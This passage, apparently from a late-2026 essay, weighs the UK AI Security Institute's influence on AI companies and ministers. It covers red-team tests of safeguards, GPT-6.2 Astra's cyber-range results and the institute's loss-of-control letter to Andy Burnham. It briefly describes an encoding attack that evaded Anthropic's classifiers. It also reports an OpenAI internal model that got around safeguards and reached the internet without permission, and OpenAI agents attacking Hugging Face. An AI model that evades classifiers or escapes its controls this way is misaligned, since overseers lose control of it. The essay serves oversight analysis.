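Anthropic gave both institutes access to its classifiers. In one successful attack, testers encoded a harmful conversation so that the classifiers did not recognise it. Anthropic wrote that it restructured its safeguards in response, to deal with that whole class of attack instead of patching that one method.

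These accounts are fairly credible because they are specific, each company admitted a serious weakness in its own product, and the institutes could have objected if the accounts were false. But the companies chose which repairs to describe, and readers cannot tell how many findings the companies did not act on. Outsiders also cannot run the same attack on the old and repaired versions.

The government's own account was vaguer. In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said the institute was working "constructively" with companies to strengthen safeguards, but did not credit it with a specific fix. It reported that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The testers could still get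 past the safeguards of every system they tried. The companies also had their own safety teams and outside testers, so the institute can claim only part of the improvement.

### No known case of a stopped release

The institute's test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in late 2026 shows that a worrying result can have little effect on a model's release. The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it expected no model released that year to beat. Its earlier simulations contained a planted route for an attacker, but this one did not, so a model had to find its own way in.

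Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while a typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168, less than many security consultants charge for a day. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it finished, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute warned that these results were a minimum and that the models could probably do more.

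OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public about two weeks before the institute published these results on 1 December. The institute had tested an earlier version without the public model's protections against hacking. In Mynet's Turkish report *GPT-6.2 Astra'dan 'ürküten' başarı*, OpenAI said it had tightened those protections in the released version and required extra checks on anyone who wanted fuller access. It did not say the test had led to either measure. It is also unclear whether the institute had finished testing before the release.

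Companies held back models in 2026 but gave other reasons, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September after an internal model got around safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training a leading model before using it for research to make future models more capable. He called the delay proactive and said no security incident had prompted it.

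| Company decision | Institute's known part | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | US centre found the flaws | OpenAI |
| OpenAI improved its biological safeguards, 2025 | British institute reported weaknesses | OpenAI |
| Anthropic restructured its safeguards, 2025 | Both institutes tested them | Anthropic |
| OpenAI paused most work on its most capable models, September 2026 | None stated | OpenAI |
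| OpenAI tightened GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking safeguards, 2026 | British institute tested an earlier version; no link stated | OpenAI |
| Anthropic delayed training its next model, November 2026 | None stated | Anthropic |

In June 2026, the Trump administration decided to keep Anthropic's newest models from foreign users, which was the closest case to a stopped release. In *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*, the journalist Rowland Manthorpe wrote that cutting off access to one of them, Fable, had caused a "major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States. The head of the US centre took part in technical meetings with Anthropic and the government at the time, but no public evidence shows that a finding by the centre led to the restriction.

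An institute may have privately stopped or delayed a release. A company that withdrew a model after a government test might prefer to present the delay as its own decision, and the institute would have reasons to keep quiet. But no such case is publicly known, so for now the companies' repairs are the best evidence that the institutes influence the industry.

### The letter to Andy Burnham

The British institute has a stronger record with ministers. On 15 April 2026, two ministers wrote to British businesses, warning that new AI models could do hacking work that had previously required rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). The institute reported the same month that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a company network. The ministers' warning was much the same as the institute's finding, and they could issue it without any new law.

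Seven months later, the institute wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about a larger danger. Its two directors signed the four-page letter, dated 29 November. Burnham quoted two passages from it to a committee of MPs the next day, and Byrne (2026) published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

One passage concerned recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a more capable successor, which then helps build a still better one. The directors wrote that AI companies were already using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually do the work without human involvement.

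They concluded that on the current course AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", with serious consequences. They repeated that they were highly uncertain. In another passage, which The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quoted, they wrote that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

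A Reuters story carried by The Straits Times also attributed to the institute the claim that self-improvement without people "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript, those are Burnham's words, spoken between the two quotations. The institute warned only that AI might outpace human control, so its published view was more cautious than some readers would have thought.

The hacking results help explain why the directors were worried. According to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the doubling time for the length of hacking tasks AI could complete alone had fallen from eight months to under five by February 2026, and the strongest later models were improving faster still. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, so at that rate the length of tasks the models could complete would have doubled before the test was ready.

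However, hacking ability is only indirect evidence about self-improvement, so the directors had good reason to sound uncertain. A model that can break into a network cannot necessarily design a better model, and the research that leads to new models may face limits that do not affect hacking, such as a shortage of computing power.

### What Burnham did

At the hearing, Burnham called for international agreement on four principles, which his office called guardrails:

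1. People can control AI systems at every level, tell when something is going wrong, and intervene.
2. Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts check how developers manage those risks, perhaps by working inside the companies.
4. AI serves good purposes, such as medicine and science, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

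Burnham asked the institute to publish its letter that afternoon and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. Britain was about to take over the presidency of the G20, and he wanted its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The leaders' summit in Manchester was set for 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

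The institute also got new work. 10 Downing Street announced that it would publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 met in Miami, and that Burnham would make its expertise available to other countries.

The AI Security Institute had begun preparing for this in October. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argued that AI was advancing faster than several of the practices for managing its risks, and that dangers were now appearing while companies were still developing a model. The institute wanted to work with developers on practices that might later become formal standards, and said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". Burnham took the same voluntary approach to companies on 30 November.

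Some critics wanted binding rules. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the data company Datactics, told IT Pro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. On the day of Burnham's statement, Amodei went further than the British government. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* described an essay in which he urged the US Congress to require risk assessments and outside evaluators, and wanted the government to have the authority to halt development of a model too powerful to contain.

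The institute had a more immediate effect on advice about cyber-attacks. It gave Burnham its results on GPT-6.2 Astra before his statement, according to Mynet. When it published them the next day, the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, urged organisations to reassess their defences at once. The centre advised them to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, disconnect systems that did not need the internet, and take old systems offline. Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, said none of this advice was new, but following it had become much more urgent.

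### Other reasons for Burnham's change of course

AI had not been one of Burnham's main interests. Manthorpe wrote shortly before Burnham took office that his team did not see AI as a priority in itself. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expected him to struggle to balance his domestic plans with growing international tensions. By December he was chairing a Cabinet committee on AI, but the letter was only one of several events in the intervening months.

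| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| September | Two Anthropic safety researchers warn publicly that AI could kill everyone; one of them resigns |
| 22 September | Burnham tells the United Nations that Britain will work towards principles and standards for the most capable AI |
| 18 November | A committee of MPs identifies ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework |
| Late November | A cyber-attack disrupts the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) |
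| 28 November | Burnham speaks to Amodei and Hassabis |
| 29 November | The institute sends its letter |
| 30 November | Burnham makes his statement; Amodei and OpenAI's leaders publish essays calling for limits |

The attack on the DWP made the danger visible to millions of people who receive benefits. Burnham told MPs that its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools, though investigators had not established who was responsible. He added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. A prime minister would have had to respond to this even without an institute.

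Company leaders also pressed for action. Burnham said that people in the AI companies, including Anthropic, had told him that "intervention is needed". Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a copy of an Axios article, reported that Hassabis endorsed his call for a global pact. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's proposals as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow and start-ups can't. Anthropic's motives deserved some suspicion because it had gone public two weeks earlier in the largest share offering ever, but Amodei was asking for powers that could also stop his own company.

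Liam Byrne, the MP who had asked Burnham about AI at the hearing, thought many of the four principles came from his own committee's report of 18 November. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* collected other explanations from political commentators. Politico's Andrew McDonald thought Downing Street needed to show that it "has a grip on the issue". Tom Ough of UnHerd credited both the letter and the DWP attack with getting Burnham "truly exercised" about AI.

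The letter cannot have caused the whole announcement, because it reached Burnham only the day before, on Sunday, and a new Cabinet committee and a plan for the G20 take longer than that to arrange. Downing Street may have already decided what to do and wanted a letter from experts to support it. Alternatively, the institute may have been giving Burnham the same advice privately for weeks and put it in writing once he was ready to act. In that case, the institute had more influence than the dates suggest.

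Burnham's explanation fits either version. He told the committee that his intervention had come from talks with the companies, from the institute and from other leaders, and he called the institute "a global asset". He chose to quote its conclusion instead of Amodei's, presumably because MPs would trust a government body more than a company that sells AI, though he may have named the institute partly out of politeness. The institute probably changed how confidently he could make the argument, and perhaps when he made it.

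The institute's safety recruits deserve only indirect credit. Neither director counts as a safety recruit, and Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung had both given up their full-time posts there. But Irving and Leung had helped build the organisation that could run the tests, while other parts of the government still saw AI mainly as a way to raise productivity. Leung may also have advised Burnham directly, since she was by then the security adviser to his AI Taskforce.

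### Whether safety researchers should take these jobs

Supporters of taking government posts can point to November 2026. Without people able to build and run Zero Energy, ministers would have had to rely on OpenAI's description of its own model or wait to see what criminals could do with it. The National Cyber Security Centre would also have had less reason to warn companies that week. When Irving joined, he had argued that technical work close to policy was especially short of senior people.

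The case for early warning is weaker for dangers that nobody can measure yet. In November, the institute told ministers what safety researchers outside government had been telling them about loss of control for years. The institute added official standing and some evidence from its own tests.

Officials also have to be careful what they say. In September Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%, according to LBC. The institute's directors could hardly have included such a number in a letter to the prime minister without starting a political crisis. Their caution may have made the warning more accurate, since nobody can calculate that probability reliably. But a civil servant who came to believe the government's response was far too weak would have to argue in private or leave.

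Critics also worry that government testers make the companies look safer than they are. In September, for example, the Cabinet Office responded to the report that Anthropic had withheld a model by citing the institute's test of GPT-6 Astra. That response might have reassured listeners about GPT-6 Astra, which was one of the two models that later broke into the institute's hardest simulated network.

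Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a more general version of this argument in a 2024 paper on the limits of evaluations. Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they cannot prove that it lacks one, because a better prompt or better software might reveal it. A reassuring result is therefore much weaker evidence than an alarming one. The government institute doesn't certify models as safe, but a minister or a company can still reassure people by saying that the government tested a model.

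A letter published by UK Parliament after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face asked ministers whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough. It also raised concern that Matt Clifford, who had been vice chair of the taskforce's advisory board and later the prime minister's AI adviser, had taken a global lobbying role. Clifford is not a safety recruit, but the recruits face the same temptation to move on, because what they learn about how a government tests models, and which results worry officials, is valuable to the companies being tested.

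Some politicians would solve the problem by giving the institute more power. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a supporter of banning superintelligence suggested making the institute the regulator. Its staff could then block a release instead of relying on the company to follow their advice. But a regulator has to follow legal procedures and defend its decisions in court, and companies might stop telling it anything the law did not require. Researchers who joined to do science also might not want to work as regulators.

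In Britain, the evidence favours safety researchers taking government posts. The recruits helped ministers understand the risks, companies repaired some safeguards after the institute's tests, and the institute has continued to publish results that embarrass the companies. Dissatisfied researchers can also leave and speak freely. The recruits do risk lending the companies legitimacy, but without testers the government would probably have relied on the companies even more.

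The American case is weaker. The US centre's budget is about an eighth of the British institute's, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), and Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. Testers at the centre can still find flaws that companies then fix, as they did with ChatGPT Agent. But officials have halted the centre's publications, so it is unclear what would happen to a finding that the White House didn't want people to read.
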